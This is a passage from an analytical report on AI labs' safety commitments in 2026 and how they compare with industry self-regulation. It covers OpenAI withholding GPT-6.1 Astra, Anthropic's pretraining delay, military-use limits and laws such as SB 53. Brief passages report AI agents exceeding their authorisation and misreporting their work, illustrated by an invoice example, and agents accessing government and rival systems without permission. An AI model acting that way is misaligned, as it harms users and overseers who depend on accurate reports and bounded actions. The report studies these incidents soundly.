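The framework is more likely to have affected internal work. Anthropic kept using Mythos internally while withholding it from the public, whereas OpenAI paused some of its own work on Astra. Unlike the High level, the Critical level applies during development, so if the framework changed anything in August 2026, it probably led to this pause. But the attack on Hugging Face had also begun inside OpenAI, during a test of unreleased models, and would have made any company more careful about internal work, so it remains unclear whether the framework caused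 the pause.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release an improved model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its scope and authorisation, or on how it told users about the work it had done.

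A shopkeeper might ask an AI agent to correct one customer's invoice. If the agent also changes forty other invoices with the same mistake, but reports only that it has corrected the invoice, it has exceeded its authority and misled her about the result. Jain described a trade-off in which training a model to stay strictly within its instructions may make it lazy, so that it gives up at the first obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models.

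Jain's published statement did not mention a threshold in the Preparedness Framework, whose main categories are biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI self-improvement. The framework does discuss safeguards against models that pursue aims of their own, so it may have influenced the decision without being mentioned. OpenAI's Model Spec is a closer match because it directs models to act within an agreed scope and be honest with users, the two points on which GPT-6.1 Astra fell short. But OpenAI has never published a minimum Spec score for release.

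Outsiders therefore cannot see the bar Jain mentioned. OpenAI could have set it months earlier as a firm condition, or managers could have decided in the last week of September that the results looked bad. It would help to know how GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, scored on the same tests. If the older model did no better, OpenAI must have raised its bar during September, and the summer's accidents would be the most likely reason.

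Those accidents were certainly on people's minds. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had accessed the websites of two American government agencies. Releasing a model with a known tendency to exceed its authority would have been hard to defend that week. Waiting also made commercial sense, because a business won't trust an agent that alters its records and gives a misleading account of what it did.

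The decision lost less revenue because customers could still buy GPT-6 Astra, a strong model. KBC nonetheless calls it a rare instance of a major developer pulling a release over safety concerns, and recalls that OpenAI held back one of its early GPT models in 2019, four years before any laboratory published a safety framework. Tony Cohn of the Alan Turing Institute welcomed the decision but argued that independent regulators should verify safety too. The Model Spec, the accidents, or the product's defects might explain the decision, and no published evidence shows which of them mattered.

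### Anthropic's announcement of 30 November 2026

Anthropic made the fullest statement of restraint by any laboratory eleven days after its shares began trading. Its chief executive had already called on the industry to slow down in September. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* lists his three steps: independent evaluators inside every frontier company, common standards among companies in democratic countries, and cooperation with other governments where feasible. Anthropic promised to take only the first step on its own.

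The November essay, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), goes further. It outlines a law limiting how fast AI may improve AI, and presents several of Anthropic's own actions as first steps towards following such a law voluntarily. The main one was a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining, the long first stage of training that gives a model most of its knowledge. Amodei explains that Anthropic had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" (passage reproduced in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). Alignment means getting a model to behave as people intend. Amodei writes that no incident caused the delay.

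*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers got better at catching misuse, which delayed some launches. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff from building more capable models to alignment, security and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.

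Constantin reports that Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before staff may use a newly trained frontier model to develop more capable ones. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* notes that safety research is exempt and that smaller research projects on new models will continue during the pretraining delay. Amodei wants the law to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

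No published rule seems to have required the delay, including the two conditional promises in version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic had no clear lead. After the summer's accidents, it also could not easily have argued that all its competitors had their risks under control. Amodei explained the delay by appealing to a higher standard that the company had recently set itself, and did not cite the policy.

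Anthropic also decided on the delay before it declared that AI was doubling the pace of its progress, so its formal finding that it had reached the threshold cannot have caused the delay. The company announced the delay a few weeks after that declaration, but Tech Trenches points out that its share prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already disclosed a recent decision to delay pretraining a new model for more than a month. Staff may still have seen the threshold coming, since the evaluation organisation METR had been studying the company's pace from the inside since August.

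The prospectus also suggests a commercial motive. NDTV reports that it explained the delay as time to strengthen protection against the theft of model weights and intellectual property, and listed the delay among the risks to investors. Any company about to spend heavily on a new model would want to stop a competitor from stealing it. The essay added alignment to the reasons. Both accounts may be true, but commercial interest is enough to explain the part of the delay that protected Anthropic's own property, with or without an ethical commitment.

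### What the delay cost, and how people received it

Six weeks is a large part of a lead that lasts only a few months. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion. If a late model cost the company just 5% of its sales for six weeks, it would lose nearly $400 million. The loss could be much smaller, because Anthropic can use the idle chips for other work. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had finished pretraining one set of models and was moving to the next stage, in which case it would have paused anyway.

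Investors reacted positively to the news. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the shares rose about 7% when the market opened. They closed up 15.9% at $106.45, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

The rise in Anthropic's share price that Monday is weak evidence of the announcement's effect, because other things could have moved the price. MSCI, a company that compiles share indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced some funds to buy the shares. Over the weekend there had also been rumours, which Anthropic had not confirmed, that it had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption. The shares had also fallen a long way before that Monday. Scripps News puts the company's value at $2 trillion on its first day of trading and about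 $1.3 trillion since. If the announcement did raise the price, that would strengthen the case for a commercial motive, because a company doesn't need a promise to make it do what its shareholders reward.

Anthropic's competitors gave no sign of stopping. Constantin notes that the day before the essay appeared, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. Amodei wanted a law to slow this kind of progress. A lab gives up more by delaying alone at such a time than by delaying along with its competitors, which is some evidence that Anthropic's leaders were sincere.

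Anthropic itself had not stopped releasing models. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after the September essay, and new versions of the Fable and Mythos models followed on 9 November, ten days before the shares began trading. Amodei had not promised in September that Anthropic would unilaterally stop launching models, so these releases broke no commitment. But the pause on general releases cannot have meant a halt to all model releases before the end of November.

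Tech Trenches makes the sharpest criticism, arguing that outsiders cannot check the delay because they never saw the original November date and will not see when pretraining starts. Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. The post concedes that a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk, which is a good reason to believe that the company moved the date. The 14-day rule has no such backing, and the company also decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt.

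Other critics wanted much more. Nolan reports that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared shortly before the share sale that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and that more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day trading began. The essay may have been partly a response to them. But the prospectus shows that Anthropic had decided on the delay weeks before either event, so these events better explain why Anthropic publicised the delay than why it chose to delay.

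The September promise of embedded evaluators is the only advance commitment in this programme. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls the promise excellent but says the evaluators have not received the full access of an employee, partly because companies have trade secrets to protect. The promise also does not account for all the access outsiders now have, because METR's review began a month before Amodei made it.

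### A delay after the pledge

Nine months after dropping its promise to pause training until it had the required security, Anthropic delayed training a model because it wanted better security. This suggests that the pledge had never mattered, since Anthropic does the same thing without it.

It is at least as plausible that the November delay was a late effect of the pledge, even though the pledge was no longer in force. For more than two years it had given Anthropic's staff a reason to ask, before each large training run, whether security was good enough. They may have kept asking after the rule was gone, especially since many of them had been hired partly on the strength of the company's promises. Internal records could show which explanation is right. If the security team's plan for January follows the old policy's drafts for higher safety levels, the pledge probably still had some influence.

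The September essay may also have had an influence. Amodei had told the whole industry to slow down, so Anthropic would have looked foolish if it had changed nothing, and the delay appears in a prospectus filed six weeks later. Aspirational statements are supposed to create this kind of pressure. But on thezvi's reading, Anthropic also told investors in that prospectus that it would do nothing on its own to pace frontier development beyond accepting evaluators. Its lawyers would have had little reason to include that statement if the essay had put the company under pressure to slow down alone.

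The delay is also in some tension with Anthropic's main argument for dropping the pledge, which was that a careful developer gains little by pausing while others carry on. The two can be reconciled, because a company may choose to delay for six weeks and still reject a pledge that could have required a pause of any length.

Anthropic gained that freedom by dropping the pledge. Under the old text, critics could have asked in January whether the company had met a security standard it had published beforehand, but now they can only ask whether it is satisfied with its own security. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei saying he could extend the delay if the company is not satisfied. Amodei accepts the general point, writing in the same essay that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete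 solution".

By early December there was no news of whether pretraining would start in January as planned. On 3 December, Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reported only that customers could still use Anthropic's existing models.

### The five decisions compared

| Decision | Published rule | What the company did | Main rival explanation | Classification |
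|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | ASL-3 safeguards if Anthropic could not rule out serious help with weapons | Released the model with weapons classifiers and tighter security | Ordinary prudence | Effective: the rule explains why the safeguards were ready and what they covered |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | No hacking threshold | Limited access to selected organisations; released a version to the public months later | Danger of the model itself; shortage of chips | Generic: Anthropic applied its policy, which did not decide the release |
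| GPT-6 Astra, August–September 2026 | Halt development at the Critical level until safeguards meet the standard | Paused some work, then released the model with restricted hacking functions | The attack on Hugging Face | Undetermined: the threshold may explain the internal pause, but so may the attack |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | None cited; the Model Spec covers scope and honesty but sets no release score | Shelved the planned release | Recent accidents; a defective product | Undetermined: OpenAI has not published the bar that the model missed |
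| Anthropic's delay, announced November 2026 | None that required it | Delayed pretraining, paused general releases, moved staff and set a 14-day wait | Protection of its own property; reputation | Undetermined: the old pledge or the September essay may have contributed |

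## Limits on military use: kept, narrowed and withdrawn

In February 2026, Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions on what the American military could do with Claude, although the government had threatened to cut the company off from all defence work. The Pentagon also wanted to buy from Google and OpenAI, which had published their own limits on military use. Google withdrew its limit, and OpenAI narrowed its own.

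### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to analyse drone video with AI. Google supplied software that helped detect objects such as vehicles, and called the work non-offensive because people reviewed whatever the software flagged. Many employees rejected that description because the same images could help the military choose targets. In April 2018, more than 3,000 of them told Pichai in a signed letter that Google "should not be in the business of war". About a dozen resigned. In June, the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would let the contract lapse the following year. The contract was worth at most about $15 million, though leaked emails showed that executives hoped for much more.

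Google published its AI principles days later. They excluded weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly facilitate injury. They also excluded surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms". This wording might not have ruled out Maven, because a manager who wanted a similar contract could have argued that its principal purpose was to sort video. The surveillance clause was even vaguer, because governments disagree about which norms they accept.

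The best evidence that the principles affected a decision came that October, when Google declined to bid for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Google said it couldn't be sure that the work would fit its principles. But it also said that it lacked the government certifications for parts of the job, and most observers expected Amazon to win. Google might therefore have stayed out even without the principles.

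Four years later, with the same principles in force, Google won a share of JEDI's successor, a contract worth up to $9 billion in total. The Pentagon had split the work among several suppliers, so Google could choose which jobs to compete for. That may be why Google found the new contract acceptable, but its cloud business had also grown, and the company wanted government customers.

Google removed the exclusions in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote in a blog post about the new principles that countries were competing for AI leadership and that democracies should lead. They also wrote that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together on AI that "supports national security". In the new principles, Google promised human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law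 and human rights. The post did not mention that Google had removed the list of excluded applications.

The reversal was striking in Hassabis's case because DeepMind's founders had reportedly insisted that their technology not be used for military purposes when Google bought the company in 2014. Staff still objected to such work, and about 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter against military contracts in 2024. But Google was resisting protest more firmly than it had in 2018. In April 2024 it dismissed about 50 employees after sit-ins over its cloud contract with the Israeli government.

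In July 2025, five months after the change, Google and three other AI companies signed Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. Google probably didn't need to drop its old exclusions to get that work, because Anthropic, one of the other three, signed while its own restrictions were in force. The Pentagon began to insist on fewer restrictions only later that year.

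### OpenAI's change of policy

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies banned "military and warfare" by name. The company then deleted those words but kept a ban on using its products to harm people or develop weapons. It said the old policy had left it unclear whether national security work that fitted its mission was allowed, such as the cybersecurity tools it was building with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

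This was a reasonable complaint about the wording. Read literally, the old ban would have stopped an army hospital from using ChatGPT to write appointment letters. But OpenAI could have added exceptions for medicine and cyber defence. Deleting the ban also allowed work much closer to combat, such as analysing intelligence and planning operations.

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, a weapons maker, on systems that protect American forces from drones. OpenAI considered this compatible with its remaining ban because the work was defensive. In June 2025, it won a contract worth up to $200 million from the Pentagon, which said the work would cover "warfighting" as well as office work.

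OpenAI agreed to supply models for classified systems on 27 February 2026, within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. The contract language it published allowed "all lawful purposes" but barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy required human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a ban on intentionally using the models for domestic surveillance of Americans. Sam Altman conceded that the rushed announcement had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

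The clause on weapons adds little to rules the Pentagon already had. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not ban the weapons. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so the department can't loosen the limit later by rewriting its directive. Even so, the contract appears to allow any use that the directive allowed in February 2026.

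OpenAI also relied on technical controls. It planned to run its models only in the cloud, with its own safeguards and security-cleared staff involved. Amodei, a competitor who had just lost the customer, called the reported safeguards "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked. Outsiders can't check whether he was right because they can't see how the safeguards work on classified systems.

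### Anthropic's two restrictions

The fullest account of Anthropic's dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, issued on 27 August 2026 in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. It sets out facts that neither side disputed. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, including versions called Claude Gov from March 2025. Anthropic's policy for these customers was looser than its public one. It allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive hacking, for example, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

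Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing those prohibitions. Once it had delivered a model, it could not see the military's prompts, change the model or switch it off. The restrictions depended on the customer honouring the contract.

For more than a year, the Pentagon accepted Anthropic's limits on military use. It granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review, and in July 2025 it signed the contract worth up to $200 million. That autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform, the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare, so it too narrowed its published limits under pressure.

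Anthropic gave different reasons for its limits on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. It said that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. That reason could stop applying as models improve. On surveillance, it argued that existing law was not written to address what AI makes possible. More capable models would make that problem worse.

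On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, ordered that every AI contract allow "any lawful use". He met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, its partners or any other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers had never raised them.

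Anthropic's new policy, which dropped the pause pledge because of competitors, took effect on the day of that meeting. Two days later, the same leaders refused to give up the company's limits on military use, although competitors were ready to take the work. They had just abandoned the pause pledge, so a general reluctance to break promises can't explain the refusal. Amodei said the company "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

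### The penalty and the two rulings

On the afternoon of 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month transition for departments such as the Pentagon. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. In March, after the American company had refused a contract term, he formally designated it a supply chain risk under two laws. That label was meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems.

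Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence-related customers, and several billion dollars in 2026. It had an interest in a high estimate because it was asking a court for help, but the department did not rebut the figures. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns.

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. In California, Judge Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied the company a fair chance to respond, and misapplied the law behind one of the designations. She added that the department remained free to choose another supplier.

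The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. According to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the law depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design a model to refuse tasks the department considered necessary and allowed by contract. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the dissenting judge thought this law, too, required malicious intent.

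The two courts also disagreed about why the government had acted, and in particular whether it would have done so if Anthropic had said nothing in public. Lin reasoned that the refusal alone would not have brought the penalties. The restrictions had been in place for two years without complaint, and Hegseth first threatened the designation after the dispute had reached the press. On 4 March, after the formal designation, the Pentagon's chief negotiator, Emil Michael, still wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here". The D.C. Circuit found no causal link between Anthropic's public advocacy and the designation. In its view, the Pentagon excluded the company for refusing a term the department considered essential.

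Both explanations fit the dates, because the public argument and the failure of the talks came in the same week. The January order on contracts supports the D.C. Circuit's explanation, since it shows that the Pentagon objected to restrictions from any supplier. But that objection doesn't explain why Hegseth told military suppliers to stop all business with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence. Lin's finding explains the breadth of the penalty better. The D.C. Circuit judged only the narrower designation and said it had "no quarrel" with her conclusions about the other law.

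If Lin is right, publishing a limit can make it harder to keep as well as harder to abandon. Backing down from its public statement would have embarrassed Anthropic in front of staff and customers, but the statement also provoked officials who might have tolerated a quiet refusal.

Under the September ruling, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their defence work, but other agencies may still buy it. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government urged the court on 18 November to refuse. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases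 since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by late November.

The department has not softened its position. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those limits are much broader than the two Anthropic insisted on in the negotiations, so he may have been describing terms it had already offered to drop.

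### Did Anthropic's limit work?

Anthropic kept its commitment in the sense that it never agreed to remove the two restrictions, and the published policy probably contributed. Because the restrictions were already in the contract, the Pentagon had to ask Anthropic to drop terms that both sides had accepted. Without them, Anthropic would have had to demand new limits from a customer that already relied on Claude. But Amodei had argued publicly against both uses, and he might have made that demand anyway. His convictions could explain both the restrictions and his defence of them.

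The restrictions' effect on the military is much harder to determine. *The Washington Post*, quoted in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*, reported in March that the Pentagon was still using Claude to support its bombing campaign in Iran. This did not necessarily breach the restrictions, because Anthropic had never objected to military operations in general. Anthropic also could not have detected a breach on its own, since it couldn't see the department's prompts.

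The Pentagon also had alternatives. Harris and Cho report that by 1 May it had agreed to use models and services from Google, xAI and six other technology companies in its classified systems. Other contractors had similarly continued the work on Maven after Google left. If one of the eight companies allows a use that Anthropic prohibits, Anthropic's restriction keeps Claude out of that use but may not prevent it. The restriction could still delay the use if Claude is better at the task or expensive to replace.

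### Why one limit held and the others did not

Precise wording helped Anthropic keep its limits, but it can't be the whole explanation. A clear limit is easier to keep if it doesn't also prohibit things the company wants to do. Anthropic's terms, "mass surveillance of Americans" and "lethal autonomous warfare", leave room for argument, since somebody must decide how many people make surveillance "mass", but they were much narrower than Google's exclusion of technologies whose principal purpose was injury. Anthropic could tell the Pentagon which two uses it refused and agree to almost everything else. OpenAI's old ban on "military and warfare" was the clearest of all, yet the company deleted it, partly because it covered so much harmless work.

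Staff pressure mattered most at Google in 2018, when the contract was small and many employees objected. By 2025 the company had done cloud work for the Pentagon for years. Anthropic's employees did not need to press their chief executive, who already agreed with them. Workers at OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They signed it in a personal capacity, and it did not bind their employers.

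Anthropic's limits had more force because they were in a contract. Google and OpenAI could change their published policies alone and at any time, while a customer who had signed Anthropic's terms needed the company's agreement to remove them. But the contract did not protect Anthropic from retaliation or stop the Pentagon from looking for other suppliers. OpenAI's agreement is also a contract, and it shows that a contract adds little if its terms mostly repeat what the law already requires.

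The money at stake doesn't explain the pattern in any simple way. Google gave up Maven when little revenue depended on it, but Anthropic held out when it faced a loss of billions. The $200 million Pentagon contract itself was worth little more than one day's revenue at Anthropic's sales rate in the third quarter of 2026. The threat to its business with other customers was more serious, and Amodei knew of it before he refused. Harris and Cho also describe one benefit of the dispute, a surge in public use of Claude. Anthropic could not have counted on this in February, but it may have expected some customers and recruits to admire the refusal.

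Leadership seems to have mattered most. Amodei was willing to lose the customer, while Google's leaders had come to believe that democracies needed their help and OpenAI's leaders were willing to accept lawful use with a few qualifications. Three companies are too few to separate the effect of leadership from other causes, and they weren't under equal pressure, since Google and OpenAI changed their policies before the Pentagon threatened anyone with a designation. If leadership is the main cause, Anthropic's limits could be less secure under a different chief executive, even if the wording stayed the same.

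### Who should decide what is lawful to do

The practical case for such limits is that a developer knows how its models fail. A general may reasonably want software that identifies targets faster, but Anthropic's engineers know better how often Claude makes mistakes when nobody checks its work. Similarly, a manufacturer can refuse to certify a part for a use it considers unsafe. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, by Foretek (2026), reports that Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and other former security officials backed Anthropic's request for a rehearing.

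The law may also be out of date. American agencies have bought phone-app location data without a warrant. A human analyst can use such data to follow a few people at a time. An AI system might combine it with other records to profile everyone in a city, and a contract allowing "all lawful uses" would permit this if Congress hadn't foreseen it. A supplier's refusal gives legislators time to consider the practice.

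The opposing case starts from accountability, since voters can remove a president and Congress can investigate a department or refuse it money, but citizens can't vote out Amodei. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement (Fox News, *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*). If he was sincere, the Pentagon was mainly defending its right to decide. Anthropic's supporters can answer that the department would then have lost little by writing the two limits into the contract. The department could reply that the next supplier might demand a limit on something it did want to do.

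Commanders also need to know that their tools will work. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects to the uncertainty when a vendor keeps control over lawful military uses of a system that a mission depends on. Michael stated that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company for an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a military that has to call a supplier during an attack is worse off than one that knows in advance what a system won't do. A company that rules on exceptions also does start to take part in military decisions.

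The two sides agree on more than the rhetoric suggests. Thayer accepts that a company may decline the government's business, and Lin accepts that the department may buy from somebody else. They disagree about whether a company may attach conditions to what it sells the military. Setting conditions that the buyer reads and accepts before signing seems close to declining part of the work, and the Pentagon accepted Anthropic's conditions. The Pentagon's objection becomes stronger once soldiers depend on a system that it can't quickly replace.

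The D.C. Circuit's reasoning may apply well beyond AI. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a logistics company that won't send staff into a war zone without enough protection would also be a supply chain risk. A government can reject a supplier's conditions without punishing the supplier for proposing them. If it may do both, other companies have a reason to leave ethical limits out of their contracts, regardless of their published principles.

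## What outside enforcement adds

Apart from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, AI companies have mostly kept, revised or dropped their promises without a court or regulator getting involved. In older industries, researchers have compared firms that promised to police themselves with firms that did not.

### Chemical companies and Responsible Care

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Polls showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so accidents at careless companies also hurt careful ones.

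The industry's trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme every member had to adopt. It had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. Members had to run a programme to reduce waste, for example, but the code set no target for the reduction. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Members assessed their own progress each year, and the association had never expelled one for doing badly.

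In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution. American factories have had to report their toxic emissions to a public register since 1987. The researchers used this register to follow 3,606 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. In 1990, 130 of those firms were members of the programme.

To compare facilities fairly, King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, counting a pound of the most dangerous 5,000 times as much as a pound of the mildest. Because large plants emit more than small ones, they then estimated what a facility of a given size and type would normally emit in a given year, and scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

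Firms that polluted more than others in the same line of business were more likely to be members of the programme. After 1990, members improved their scores more slowly than non-members. This difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers controlled for fixed differences between firms, so they are cautious about claiming that the programme did harm. But they found no evidence that it made members improve faster.

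Meanwhile, the industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half. A study of members alone would probably have attributed some of that progress to Responsible Care. Comparing members with non-members could, however, understate the programme's effect. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The programme may also have drawn public attention to non-members, whose improvement sped up after 1990.

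King and Lenox suggest that membership in Responsible Care worked as a "smoke screen" that let poor performers look like everybody else while putting in little effort. They contrast this with the American nuclear industry, whose own safety institute twice passed its assessments of plants to the federal regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one instance. They conclude that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", though they acknowledge that Responsible Care is only one case.

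By 2002, the programme had replaced its codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to an industry representative quoted in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

### Factories that promised to police themselves

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, asked when such promises lead to better conduct. They studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003, comparing those that had committed to finding, reporting and correcting their own violations with those that had not.

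Facilities were more likely to keep the commitment if regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily. They were also more likely to keep it if they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. These findings are compatible, because a company that makes a promise only to escape a penalty may have no other reason to keep it. Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement".

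Some of this probably applies to AI. Like the Responsible Care codes, safety frameworks often require an activity, such as testing, without specifying a result, and the companies assess themselves. AI laboratories also share a reputation, so when one company's agents break into another company's computers, people ask what every laboratory's agents might do.

The differences are large, though. Only about a dozen developers have frameworks, which makes it easier for them to watch each other but rules out a statistical comparison like King and Lenox's. There were also few nuclear companies, but regulation limited competition between them, while AI laboratories compete fiercely. The biggest problem for researchers is that AI has no equivalent of the emissions register. Researchers can measure a factory's pollution every year, but the disasters that safety frameworks are supposed to prevent may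 never happen, even at a careless company.

### California's SB 53

California has made safety frameworks a legal duty. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) reports that the state's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025. The law took effect in January 2026, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations.

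Such a developer has to publish a framework for catastrophic risks, which the law defines as incidents that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The framework must cover thresholds, safeguards, security and the company's internal use of its models, among other things. The developer also publishes a report with each new model. It must update the framework every year and report its assessments of catastrophic risk to the state, according to the law firm ZwillGen (2025).

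The law also requires developers to implement the protocols they publish, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). A company breaks the law if it violates its own framework or makes misleading statements about its compliance. But the company still chooses its own thresholds, much as the chemical companies chose their own targets for waste.

A company can also change its framework. After a material modification, it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification, and Zhu points out that the law does not define "material modification". A company about to breach its framework could apparently change the rule, release the model the next day and publish its justification four weeks later.

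California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. At its third-quarter 2026 sales rate, Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes, so a single fine would matter mainly for the embarrassment, although fines for several violations could add up.

SB 53 may do more by protecting employees. Whistleblowers can sue if their company retaliates, and since it is now illegal for a company to break its framework, reporting that it did so can count as reporting a violation of the law. That addresses part of the complaint in the 2024 open letter from OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff. However, the protection mainly covers employees whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks, so an engineer on another team who notices a problem may not be covered.

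The Attorney General needs people who can tell whether a company has followed a technical document. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) reports that the office planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". These hires would be the kind of informed outsiders King and Lenox had in mind, but a few specialists will struggle to keep up with laboratories that employ thousands.

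### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to do this. Signing the code is voluntary. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Companies that accept that chapter must write a safety and security framework, follow it, and send each update to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. Each update must list how and why the text changed. The companies must also send the AI Office a report on each covered model before putting it on the market. They have to publish much less, in some cases only a summary. The AI Office therefore receives more information than California requires companies to publish, but journalists and researchers may see less than California's rules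 would give them.

A company can depart from the Code without breaking the law if it can show that it met the Act's requirements in another way. If it cannot, the European Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual sales of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. The Commission can also demand information, test a model itself and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. These powers took effect only in August 2026, and no fine under them had become public by the end of November.

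### Misleading customers and investors

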